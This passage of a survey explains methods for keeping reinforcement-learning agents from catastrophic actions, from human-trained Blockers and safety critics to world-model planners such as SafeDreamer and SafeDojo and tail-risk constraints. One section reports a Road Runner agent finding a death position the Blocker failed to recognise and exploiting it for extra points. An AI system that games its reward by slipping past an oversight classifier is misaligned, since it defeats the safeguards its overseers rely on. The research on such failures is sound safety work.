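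| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions nobody blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but the rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any game.

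A player can avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle only has to move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier, and the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to veto it at that point.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It stopped every catastrophe even when the researchers paired it with an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But "near the bottom of the screen" is a very simple visual concept, and the result was different in Road Runner.

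### How an agent got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a bird collects points while a coyote chases it. Learning agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets them repeat part of it, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. The Blocker was meant to stop this by preventing all deaths on Level 1.

An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate low until, after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike the others in the game. The death rate then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

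The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still amounts to 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

The Blocker's training examples came from a beginner, and the agent it had to stop was no longer one. A test on held-out frames from the first phase would not have revealed the gap, since those frames came from the same beginner. The agent's own learning made matters worse: random exploration turned up a death that the Blocker didn't recognise, and the extra points then reinforced it. (Deliberate search for such failures is a research method in its own right.)

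### Agents forget what they must not do

The Blocker could be removed if the agent eventually learned to avoid the catastrophe on its own. To check whether this happens, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move. It did so about once in 80 episodes. They then varied whether the agent picked its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one, and whether it was still learning.

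| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. The rate of catastrophes fell only when the researchers switched learning off. While the agent kept learning, the probability of the catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which is high enough that the agent will soon try it again.

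The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, a known weakness of neural networks. Each update changes parameters that also encode earlier learning. An agent that avoids the dangerous area gets no new experience of it, so nothing corrects these changes until the agent returns. This also explains why the agents that nobody blocked had to cause a catastrophe periodically to relearn how harmful it was.

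With the Blocker in place, an agent that relapses only receives a penalty, and it relearns to avoid the action without harming anyone. If the Blocker had been removed while the agent was still learning, every attempt would have been a real catastrophe. Removing it is therefore defensible only once the agent has stopped learning, and even then the evidence is a finite test in a game that didn't change. The Blocker's training is over, so it can't forget in this way, but it also can't adapt when an agent finds something new, as happened in Road Runner.

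### What the human labour costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time $C$ with a simple product:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch per catastrophe. In Pong, these values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

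The ratio was this low only because an untrained agent constantly tries the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had the team started with an agent that careful, a human would have had to watch for 110 days without a break to teach the same simple concept. Better agents therefore require more human labour, because they supply fewer examples of what the classifier has to recognise.

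Catastrophes that are hard to reach have the same effect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges to fall from, and the researchers estimated that overseeing it would take a person a year or more. A smaller version of the problem occurred in *Space Invaders*. After a few vetoes for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed at the left edge and never went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right.

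A catastrophe that is harder to recognise raises the other two factors, because the person needs longer for each decision and the classifier needs more examples. Confirming that the classifier works also takes more examples. If it catches all of 120 fresh test catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence). As with rollouts, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss, which at the careful agent's ratio means more than seven years of watching. These bounds hold only if future catastrophes resemble the tested ones.

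The researchers' proposed remedies included having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching; calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation; and having the agent use a world model to work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

### Imagining the next steps before judging them

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, addressed the last of these. Their system trains a Blocker on human labels as before, but applies it to states that a learned dynamics model predicts several steps ahead. Before each action, the system simulates the current policy in the model, and the Blocker estimates the probability of catastrophe at every simulated step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and searches the model for a sequence of actions that makes progress and avoids danger. The planner executes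 the first action, then the system repeats the check.

In two versions of a simple task, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the first, it can brake from full speed in one step, so a Blocker that judges only the next action is enough. In the second, its top speed is 0.025 and it can slow by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. A veto just before the forbidden area then comes too late, as it would for the valve of the water tank.

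Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on these tasks and three others, with a simulated robot arm and a four-legged walker. The one-step Blocker worked well on the task where the puck brakes at once but could not protect the agent effectively in the other four. The version with lookahead came close to zero catastrophes in both puck tasks and had fewer than the one-step Blocker in the rest. Looking further ahead than necessary made little difference, but a lookahead shorter than the braking distance detects danger too late to stop, so the designer needs to know roughly how early danger begins.

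The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method. The researchers labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, so that the person wouldn't have to predict what would happen, and they gave both systems the same Blocker. An overseer who looked ahead could have vetoed the puck's approach much earlier. Still, having the model make the predictions saves the person real work. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the walker.

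To gather enough examples in that time, the researchers sometimes started the agent right next to the obstacle and withheld the penalty for collisions, so that it would not learn to avoid them too quickly. This works in a simulator, but on a real machine someone would have to let the collisions happen or intercept them just in time. The system also averages the estimates of four dynamics models and four Blockers. If one dynamics model correctly predicts a crash and the other three predict a clear path, the average is only about 0.25.

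### A list of mistakes never to repeat

A more modest goal is to let each catastrophic mistake happen only once. ShieldPPO, from Shperberg, Liu and Stone's *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), adds a table to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When an action turns out to be catastrophic, the system stores the state and action in the table, and the agent can no longer choose that action in that state. Entries stay in the table, whereas a neural network can lose what it has learned. Several agents can also share the table, so that when one car in a fleet makes a mistake, the others can't repeat it.

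This method depends on three assumptions that Shperberg and colleagues call strong. The environment must have discrete states, because in a continuous one the agent almost never meets the same state twice. The table must fit in memory. The agent must also be told which action was catastrophic, which can be hard to determine because the last action before a crash is often not the one that made it unavoidable. For real accidents, the researchers suggest that a simulator or a team of investigators could find the cause afterwards.

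ShieldPPO was tested in a grid world where, in about 6% of episodes, some tiles contain lava. The agent can't see the lava, but it receives a code for the layout it is in. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that learned the best route, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. A risk-averse competitor made fewer mistakes overall, but mostly because it hardly moved. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

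Since the lava is invisible, no algorithm could have learned what it looks like and avoided it elsewhere. The researchers chose this so that each tile would stand for a different kind of accident, but it also favours a table. There are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible layouts, so an agent that may make every mistake once can go on making new ones for as long as it runs. In the stairwell example, the robot's state doesn't include whether the floor is wet, so after one fall the table would forbid that move on dry days too, while still permitting the same move from the next spot along the landing.

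### Safety critics

Approximate model-based shielding uses safety critics to extend its short rollouts, but these critics can also work without a world model. A safety critic directly estimates the chance that the agent will fail later if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe* that a classifier trained on single steps can't estimate this, because the failure may come many steps after the action that led to it.

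The critic therefore learns from its own later estimates. In the notation of Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, the equation is:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The cost $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over the possible next states and the actions that the policy $\pi$ would choose there. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to failures further in the future. A run ends at the first failure, so the factor $(1-c_t)$ removes the second term when $c_t = 1$.

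Suppose a robot is two steps from the edge of a staircase and drives forward. The critic currently rates this at 0.10. The robot doesn't fall. It arrives one step from the edge, where the critic rates the policy's next action at 0.60. With a discount of 0.9, the equation gives a target of

$$0 + (1-0)\times 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.54$$

Training then moves the old estimate towards the target. If it moves halfway, the new estimate is $0.10 + 0.5 \times (0.54-0.10) = 0.32$. The estimate has more than tripled, even though nothing bad happened, because the robot reached a place where the critic's harm estimates were already high. After many such updates, the high estimates at the edge raise the estimates for actions further away that lead towards it.

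Discounting understates the risk of distant failures. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, a fall that is certain to happen in 16 steps has a value of $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. The value equals the actual probability of failure only when the discount is 1.

A more basic limit is that the critic needs at least one failure in its training data. The recursion can propagate predicted harm from a failure back to earlier actions, but if the data contain no failures, $c_t$ is always 0, and a critic that outputs 0 for every action satisfies the equation exactly. The early systems differ mainly in where these failures came from.

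Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a setting where failure is tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot, and then used the critic to restrict it while it learned a harder task. In their tests, all in simulation, a four-legged robot learned to run faster while falling in about 5% of episodes, roughly a third as often as without the critic. In a task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the failure rate was 1%. They also prove that the policy stays within the risk limit $\epsilon$ throughout the second phase, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the first phase covered every state and action encountered in the second. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. The proof therefore doesn't cover rare catastrophes, such as a fall on the dry landing, which has a 0.5% chance, when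 the robot's limit is 5%.

Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the critic on recorded examples of violations, which a person can stage under supervision before the robot begins to learn. When the critic's estimate of the risk of a violation exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy steers the robot back to safer states. They report that the ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than with the next best method in simulation, and three times higher on a physical robot.

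In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained an agent without a safe practice environment. They acknowledged that this makes zero failures impossible, because the agent must fail a few times to learn what failure is. To limit failures, they trained the safety critic to overestimate danger. An extra term in the training objective raises the critic's danger estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so an untried action looks dangerous until experience shows otherwise. This reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

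### Learned cost models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly tries to reduce the labeling effort. Saunders and colleagues needed a decision on every frame. *TraCeS* (2025) uses only an "accept" or "reject" verdict on each whole run and learns how much each step contributed to the violation. Someone must still label new runs during training. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use a fixed set of recordings in which a human or automatic monitor stopped each unsafe run at the first violation.

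Gelo and colleagues train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether the monitor will have to stop a run. Each step's cost is the rise in this prediction. If the prediction goes from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.60 to 0.90 over four steps and the run then ends in a stop, the steps receive costs of 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30, and the last one also gets the missing 0.10. The total is always 1 for a stopped run and 0 for a safe one, so the sum that a cost budget limits stays the same. Gelo and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore doesn't change, however poor the network's predictions are. Because the proof holds for any predictions, it does not show whether the costs fall on the right steps. A network that always predicts 0 would put the whole cost on the last step, just as the original labels did.

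In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, each with 5,000 recorded runs, the redistribution cut violation rates roughly fivefold. It beat methods including a classifier trained to recognise unsafe runs and their stopping points. The classifier's warnings faded quickly with distance from the crash, while the new costs rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The method also coped better with stop signals up to 15 steps early or late. Gelo and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of reward, although with so few training runs a moderate loss could easily go undetected. They add that a step can receive a high cost because it tends to come before crashes, even if it doesn't cause them.

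Other researchers ask people to compare two runs and say which is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that these comparisons only rank the runs, while a cost budget needs amounts. Suppose a policy brushes a wall in 90% of runs and crashes in 10%. If the costs are 0.1 and 1, the expected cost is 0.19, but if they are 0.1 and 10, it is 1.09. Both versions rank a crash as worse than brushing the wall, but only the first meets a budget of 0.5. Misjudging the size of a cost matters most for rare disasters. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that people's preferences usually mix safety with other aims in unknown proportions, whereas earlier methods assume that someone has already separated them.

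These methods make it easier to learn from past failures. Gelo and colleagues' driving data, for instance, came partly from policies trained without regard to safety, which crashed often. This is useful for a company with years of accident records, but it doesn't help with a kind of accident that has never occurred.

### Asking before acting

In a different line of work, the person stays available and the agent decides when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation but never observes how risky its own actions are. The paper requires the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, which is much stricter than the usual standard of a small average error. For example, an average risk of 1% per step still means 100 expected catastrophes over 10,000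 steps if the agent can carry on after each.

They first show that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of questions both go to zero over time. It asks when the situation is unlike those in which it has already received advice.

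This relies on advice carrying over between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Following advice meant for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them. The agent doesn't need the value of $L$, but its description of the situation must include the features that affect the risk. The robot at the stairwell describes wet and dry landings identically, so it computes a distance of zero and doesn't ask.

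The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also pursue a reward in an environment where some errors are permanent. The average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero, but the guaranteed rate depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The total shortfall over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. To cut the average to a tenth, an agent needs 10,000 times as many steps if the description has one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as many if it has ten. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent may do far better. The standard is still the mentor's own record, so the agent will drive across the wet floor if the mentor would have.

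## Planning under a cost limit inside a learned world model

An agent that plans inside a learned world model does not need a mentor if it has a cost signal and a cost limit. The best-known example is SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024. Newer systems have surpassed it, but several are still compared against it or keep parts of its design.

### From camera image to predicted cost

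SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, the world model behind Goodall and Belardinelli's learned shield. At each step $t$, an encoder compresses the camera image $o_t$ into a code $z_t$, which consists of 48 variables that can each take one of 48 values. A second component, $h_t$, carries a memory of earlier images and actions. Together they form the latent state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, o_t)\\
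\text{memory:}\quad & h_{t+1} = f_\phi(h_t, z_t, a_t)\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & \hat z_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_{t+1})\\
\text{read-outs:}\quad & \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t,\ \hat o_t \ \text{ from } s_t
\end{aligned}
$$

An imagined rollout starts from the encoded current image and then uses only predicted codes $\hat z$. Separate networks predict the reward and cost from each latent state, and two critics estimate future reward and cost.

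All these networks train together on recorded experience. They learn to predict the code that the encoder will produce from the next image, and to form latent states from which the model can reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost. The planner doesn't use the reconstructed images, but when Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction, the agent's cost no longer fell during training. A larger code lowered the cost further. Both results suggest that the cost predictor works only if the latent state keeps the details of the scene that matter for safety. Unsafe steps are scarce in the recordings, and giving them extra weight in training seemed to help.

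### Searching for a plan within the limit

SafeDreamer plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu published in 2018. A plan is a sequence of 15 actions, each a short list of numbers such as a turn and a forward push. For every decision, the planner does the following:

1. It draws 500 action sequences from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and spread for each action.
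2. It imagines each sequence in the world model and estimates the reward and the cost.
3. It marks a sequence as safe if the cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is below the limit.
4. If too few sequences are safe, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first. If enough are safe, it discards the others and ranks the safe ones by reward.
5. It takes the sequences at the top of the ranking and sets the mean and spread of the distribution to theirs.
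6. After six rounds, it draws a sequence from the final distribution and executes only the first action. It then plans again from the next image.

This adds up to 3,000 imagined sequences, or 45,000 imagined steps, for a single action.

Here is one round for a plan with a single number, the steering angle, and a cost limit of 0.03:

| Steering | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
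| −0.8 | 2 | 0.00 | yes |
| −0.4 | 4 | 0.01 | yes |
| −0.2 | 5 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.06 | no |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.30 | no |

If the planner requires at least two safe candidates and keeps the best two, it keeps the steering angles −0.4 and −0.2. The next round draws from a distribution with mean −0.3 and spread 0.1, although the model predicted almost twice the reward for an angle of 0.5. If all five candidates had been over the limit, the planner would have kept the two with the lowest cost and tried to increase reward later.

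The limit of 0.03 comes from SafeDreamer's own settings. The rule for a plan of $H$ steps in an episode of $L$ steps, leaving out a slight discount, is

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\hat c_i < b$$

With $H = 15$, $L = 1{,}000$ and a limit of $b = 2$, the predicted cost of the whole plan must stay below 0.03. The usual limit in these tasks is 25, which would allow 0.375. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the learned cost model predicts a tiny positive cost even when the robot is perfectly safe, so no plan would pass a limit of zero.

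The scaling assumes that the rest of the episode will resemble the next 15 steps. The planner therefore ignores a hazard at step 16, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when danger lies beyond its horizon. One of their comparisons suggests that a more accurate model would not solve this problem. They ran the same kind of search in the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, though with only 150 sequences per round and no critics. The search still had trouble keeping the robot safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic.

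Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, object that the method treats its cost estimates as correct and its limit as fixed. Their system, SPOWL, also trains a safe policy and simulates it in the world model. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high as the average for the policy's rollouts and its predicted cost is no higher. SPOWL then takes the plan's first action only if the critics' estimates for it are at least as good as those for the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action. An error that inflates every cost estimate by the same amount no longer rules out every plan, although a search over many plans can still favour those whose cost the model underestimates.

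### The Lagrange multiplier as a price on cost

The cost limit separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't make the planner prefer the safer of two acceptable plans. Two of SafeDreamer's three versions therefore also use a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight $\lambda$ from the constrained decision problem. In that problem the policy maximises the following expression, while $\lambda$ minimises it:

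$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

$J^R$ and $J^C$ are the expected total reward and cost in the world model. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. It rises while the cost exceeds $b$, because a higher $\lambda$ then makes the expression smaller. Otherwise, it falls towards zero.

The simplest update rule comes from a later system, *SafeDojo* (2026):

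$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the latest batch of rollouts, and 0.2 is the budget. Suppose a robot arm can reach straight across an obstacle, for a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 0.9, or go around it, for a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.1. At a price of 0.24, the direct movement is worth 1.2 − 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.984 and the detour 0.976, so training favours the direct movement. If the batch has an average cost of 0.6, the first update is

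$$0.24 + 0.05 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.26$$

The direct movement is now worth 0.966 and the detour 0.974, so training favours the detour. Suppose the average cost then drops to 0.1. The second update is

$$0.26 + 0.05 \times (0.1 - 0.2) = 0.255$$

The detour is still slightly ahead. But after two more batches at that cost, the price is 0.245 and the direct movement wins again.

Such swings are a known problem, and SafeDreamer's planner dampens them with a rule from control engineering that also reacts to how fast the cost has been rising. The planner uses the penalty weight on cost only to reorder plans that have already passed the cost limit, and the published settings cap that weight at 0.1, so the limit probably affects the choice of plan more than the weight does.

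### Planning at each step or training a policy

SafeDreamer has planning versions, with and without the multiplier, and a version that trains a policy on imagined rollouts. This last version starts 15-step rollouts from recorded situations and adjusts the policy to increase reward and reduce cost. The trained policy doesn't search for plans, so it suits robots that have to react quickly. However, only the multiplier enforces the cost limit in this version, because nothing filters the policy's actions.

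The planner without the multiplier earned more reward than the trained policy when the robot had to dodge moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movement while acting. The trained policy did better at pushing a box. The best technique for that task is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planner had difficulty finding by searching a few hundred short action sequences.

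### How near "nearly zero" is to zero

The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A robot has to reach targets, push a box to them or press buttons. It incurs a cost for entering hazard zones or touching pillars, fragile vases or moving obstacles. Each evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that never moves has a cost of zero, so cost has to be judged together with reward.

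In five camera-based tasks, Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which ignores cost, and with LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, two earlier systems that combine a world model with a Lagrange multiplier. In two tasks with numerical inputs, they also compared it with methods that have no world model, such as versions of PPO with a multiplier. The trained-policy version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. All the competing methods with a cost limit had to meet a limit of 2 instead of the usual 25, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

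A percentage doesn't tell us how many unsafe events remain. Three further experiments, again with the trained policy, give absolute figures:

| Task | System | Performance | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
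| MetaDrive | PPO with a fixed penalty | 72% of drives arrive | 14.1 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 100% of drives arrive | 2.2 |

In Car-Racing, where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, SafeDreamer skidded for about one step in 25 episodes and lost under 2% of the reward. In FormulaOne, a harder visual task, it lost about a fifth of the reward. In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the car still spent about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road. "Nearly zero" cost therefore covers both a rare skid and what would be a serious accident rate for a real car.

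The evaluations also cover only ten episodes per trained agent. Even if five agents completed all their episodes without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 6% per episode.

These figures exclude training, when the agent has to learn what an unsafe event looks like. SafeDreamer collects its first recordings by acting at random. In FormulaOne, the cost came close to zero only after 1.5 million training steps. Huang and colleagues only plot the average cost during training, but a similar agent that Goodall and Belardinelli tested, DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty, gives an idea of the scale. It committed about one violation every 40 frames in their easiest Safety Gym task.

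Other researchers have tried to make this phase safer. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on existing recordings, then uses a world model to fine-tune it online. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration to cases where the cost function is itself learned. The guarantee holds only if the model reliably estimates how uncertain its cost predictions are.

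### PIGDreamer and USB-RL

During training, a simulator can provide information that the robot's camera doesn't capture, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information in training but doesn't need it afterwards. It trains a second world model on the true state. The critics and the reward and cost predictors can use the extra information, but the policy receives only camera input. Training also moves the latent state computed from camera input closer to one computed with the extra information. This alignment accounted for most of the improvement, while giving the extra information to the critics alone added little.

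The PIGDreamer paper claims to prove that agents without the extra information underestimate future costs. The proof is sound for reward, because an agent that knows more can do at least as well. The paper then applies the same inequality to cost, still taking the maximum over the agent's actions. But the agent should minimize cost, and replacing the maximum with a minimum reverses the inequality. The case for PIGDreamer therefore depends on its experiments.

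On Guard, a benchmark in which legged robots must reach a goal past hazards, PIGDreamer earned an average reward of 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer, but took 28% longer to train. Its average cost was slightly higher, at 4.59 compared with 4.24. With a humanoid robot, both systems had costs above 10, although PIGDreamer's limit is 2. For Safety-Gymnasium, the paper's tables list different costs for PIGDreamer on the same task: 0.43, 0.93 and 4.2 on the car task, and 2.01 and 12.5 on the button task. The gain in reward looks substantial, but the evidence that PIGDreamer is safer than SafeDreamer is weak.

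*Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (ICML 2026) introduced USB-RL, which replaces the weight on cost with a learned score. A weight trades reward for cost at the same rate whether the agent is far below its limit or close to it. USB-RL learns its score by comparing pairs of long-term outcomes, on the principle that more reward is better and more cost is worse. These comparisons need no human labels. The planner first removes unsafe imagined actions, as SafeDreamer does, and then ranks the rest by score. When one outcome has both more reward and more cost than another, the principle doesn't determine which is better. These are the cases that need a trade-off, so much depends on how the learned score ranks them. According to the paper, USB-RL achieved strong returns with substantially fewer violations than earlier methods in robot-control and driving benchmarks.

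### SafeDojo and training in imagined video

SafeDojo, from June 2026, applies the same ideas to vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its world model is an adapted version of the video generator Wan 2.2. From one starting image, the policy generates 16 different trajectories, and the world model generates a video of each, eight movements at a time. One network estimates from the frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. Training then subtracts the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight, and reinforces the trajectories that did better than the rest of the group.

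The policy can improve without hitting anything in the real world, but the contact predictor still has to learn from collisions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 simulated trajectories, half with a collision. Adapting the system to a physical robot took another 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

In SafeLIBERO, a simulated arm has to handle objects without touching nearby obstacles. SafeDojo completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, against 45.00% for the best competitor, SafeVLA, which learns without a world model. When obstacles were in places the systems had not trained on, the rates were virtually the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%. SafeDojo's overall success rate in the first setting was 64.50%, so in about 11% of episodes the arm completed the task but hit something. In a small number of trials on a physical robot, SafeDojo succeeded in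 76% and did so safely in 70%.

The contact predictor takes the current latent state and the proposed movements as input, but not the video predicted to follow from them. When the researchers added the predicted video in one task, safe success rose from 48% to 50% and overall success fell from 60% to 58%. In that test, predicting the results of the next eight movements added almost nothing to judging their risk directly. The paper suggests that errors in the predicted video made the extra input noisy.

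*SafeDojo* also shows that even when the weight on cost is adjusted during training, results can depend on choosing a good starting value. In the same task, a starting weight of 0.1 led to a safe success rate of 38%, 0.2 to 58%, and 0.6 to 26%. Training consists of 20 to 100 updates, and because costs can't be negative, each update can lower the weight by at most 0.01. After 20 updates, a weight that began at 0.6 is still at least 0.4.

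Keeping the predicted cost within the limit also didn't prevent collisions. At the checkpoint the researchers selected, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half of the permitted 0.2. With the best initial penalty weight, the arm still completed the task but hit an obstacle in 16% of episodes. The researchers caution that meeting the limit in the world model's predictions doesn't establish that the robot will meet it in use.

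### When an average hides a disaster

All the budgets above limit an expected cost, and an average can conceal a rare disaster. Take an event with a cost of 1,000 that happens in one episode out of 10,000. It adds

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000 = 0.1$$

to the expected cost per episode. That is 0.4% of a budget of 25, and only 5% of SafeDreamer's stricter budget of 2. The constraint also treats it exactly like a scratch with a cost of 0.1 in every episode.

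The Lagrange multiplier doesn't help much. If the system updates the multiplier after every 100 episodes, about 99 out of 100 updates will use batches without the event. In the remaining batch, the event raises the average by 10, so the multiplier jumps and then drifts back down.

A designer can assign the event a higher cost. If the event has a probability of one in 10,000, its cost would have to be 250,000 to use up a budget of 25 on its own. But then a harmless plan would also use up the whole budget if the model wrongly gave the event that probability. Few learned models are accurate enough to avoid such errors, so the planner would reject many harmless plans.

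In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues propose MaxSafe, which first minimises the probability of anything unsafe and then looks for the highest reward among the safest policies. It needs no exchange rate between reward and risk, because an agent cannot accept more risk for more reward, but it ignores severity. If both a scratch and an explosion count as unsafe, MaxSafe ranks a one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion as safer than a one-in-1,000 chance of a scratch.

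The usual reply is to constrain the worst outcomes separately. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure common in finance, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_q \Big\{\, q + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - q,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best $q$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess over $q$ within that fraction. A tail constraint keeps this sum, instead of the plain average, below the budget.

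Whether that catches the disaster depends on $\alpha$. If every other episode has a cost of zero, then $q$ is zero and the tail average is $0.1/\alpha$, as long as $\alpha$ is at least one in 10,000:

| Episodes that the constraint averages over | Average cost | Over a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | no |
| Worst 5% | 2 | no |
| Worst 1% | 10 | no |
| Worst 0.1% | 100 | yes |
| Worst 0.01% | 1,000 | yes |

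A constraint on the worst 5% of outcomes can still allow a plan that risks the disaster. To rule it out, the designer has to constrain the worst 0.4% or less, which requires already having some idea of how rare the disaster is. SafeDojo's cost measure only resembles this kind of constraint. It averages the 16 riskiest steps within each trajectory, but the budget applies to the average over all trajectories, so a single terrible trajectory can be averaged out.

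Estimating a narrower tail takes more data. SafeDreamer's main comparison took two million training steps, or about 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The worst 0.1% of those is two episodes. The disaster has an 18% chance of occurring at least once in 2,000 episodes. The true tail average is 100, but the estimate is 0 if the disaster doesn't occur and 500 if it occurs once. A 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once requires about 30,000 episodes, or 30 million steps, and outside a simulator each occurrence does real harm.

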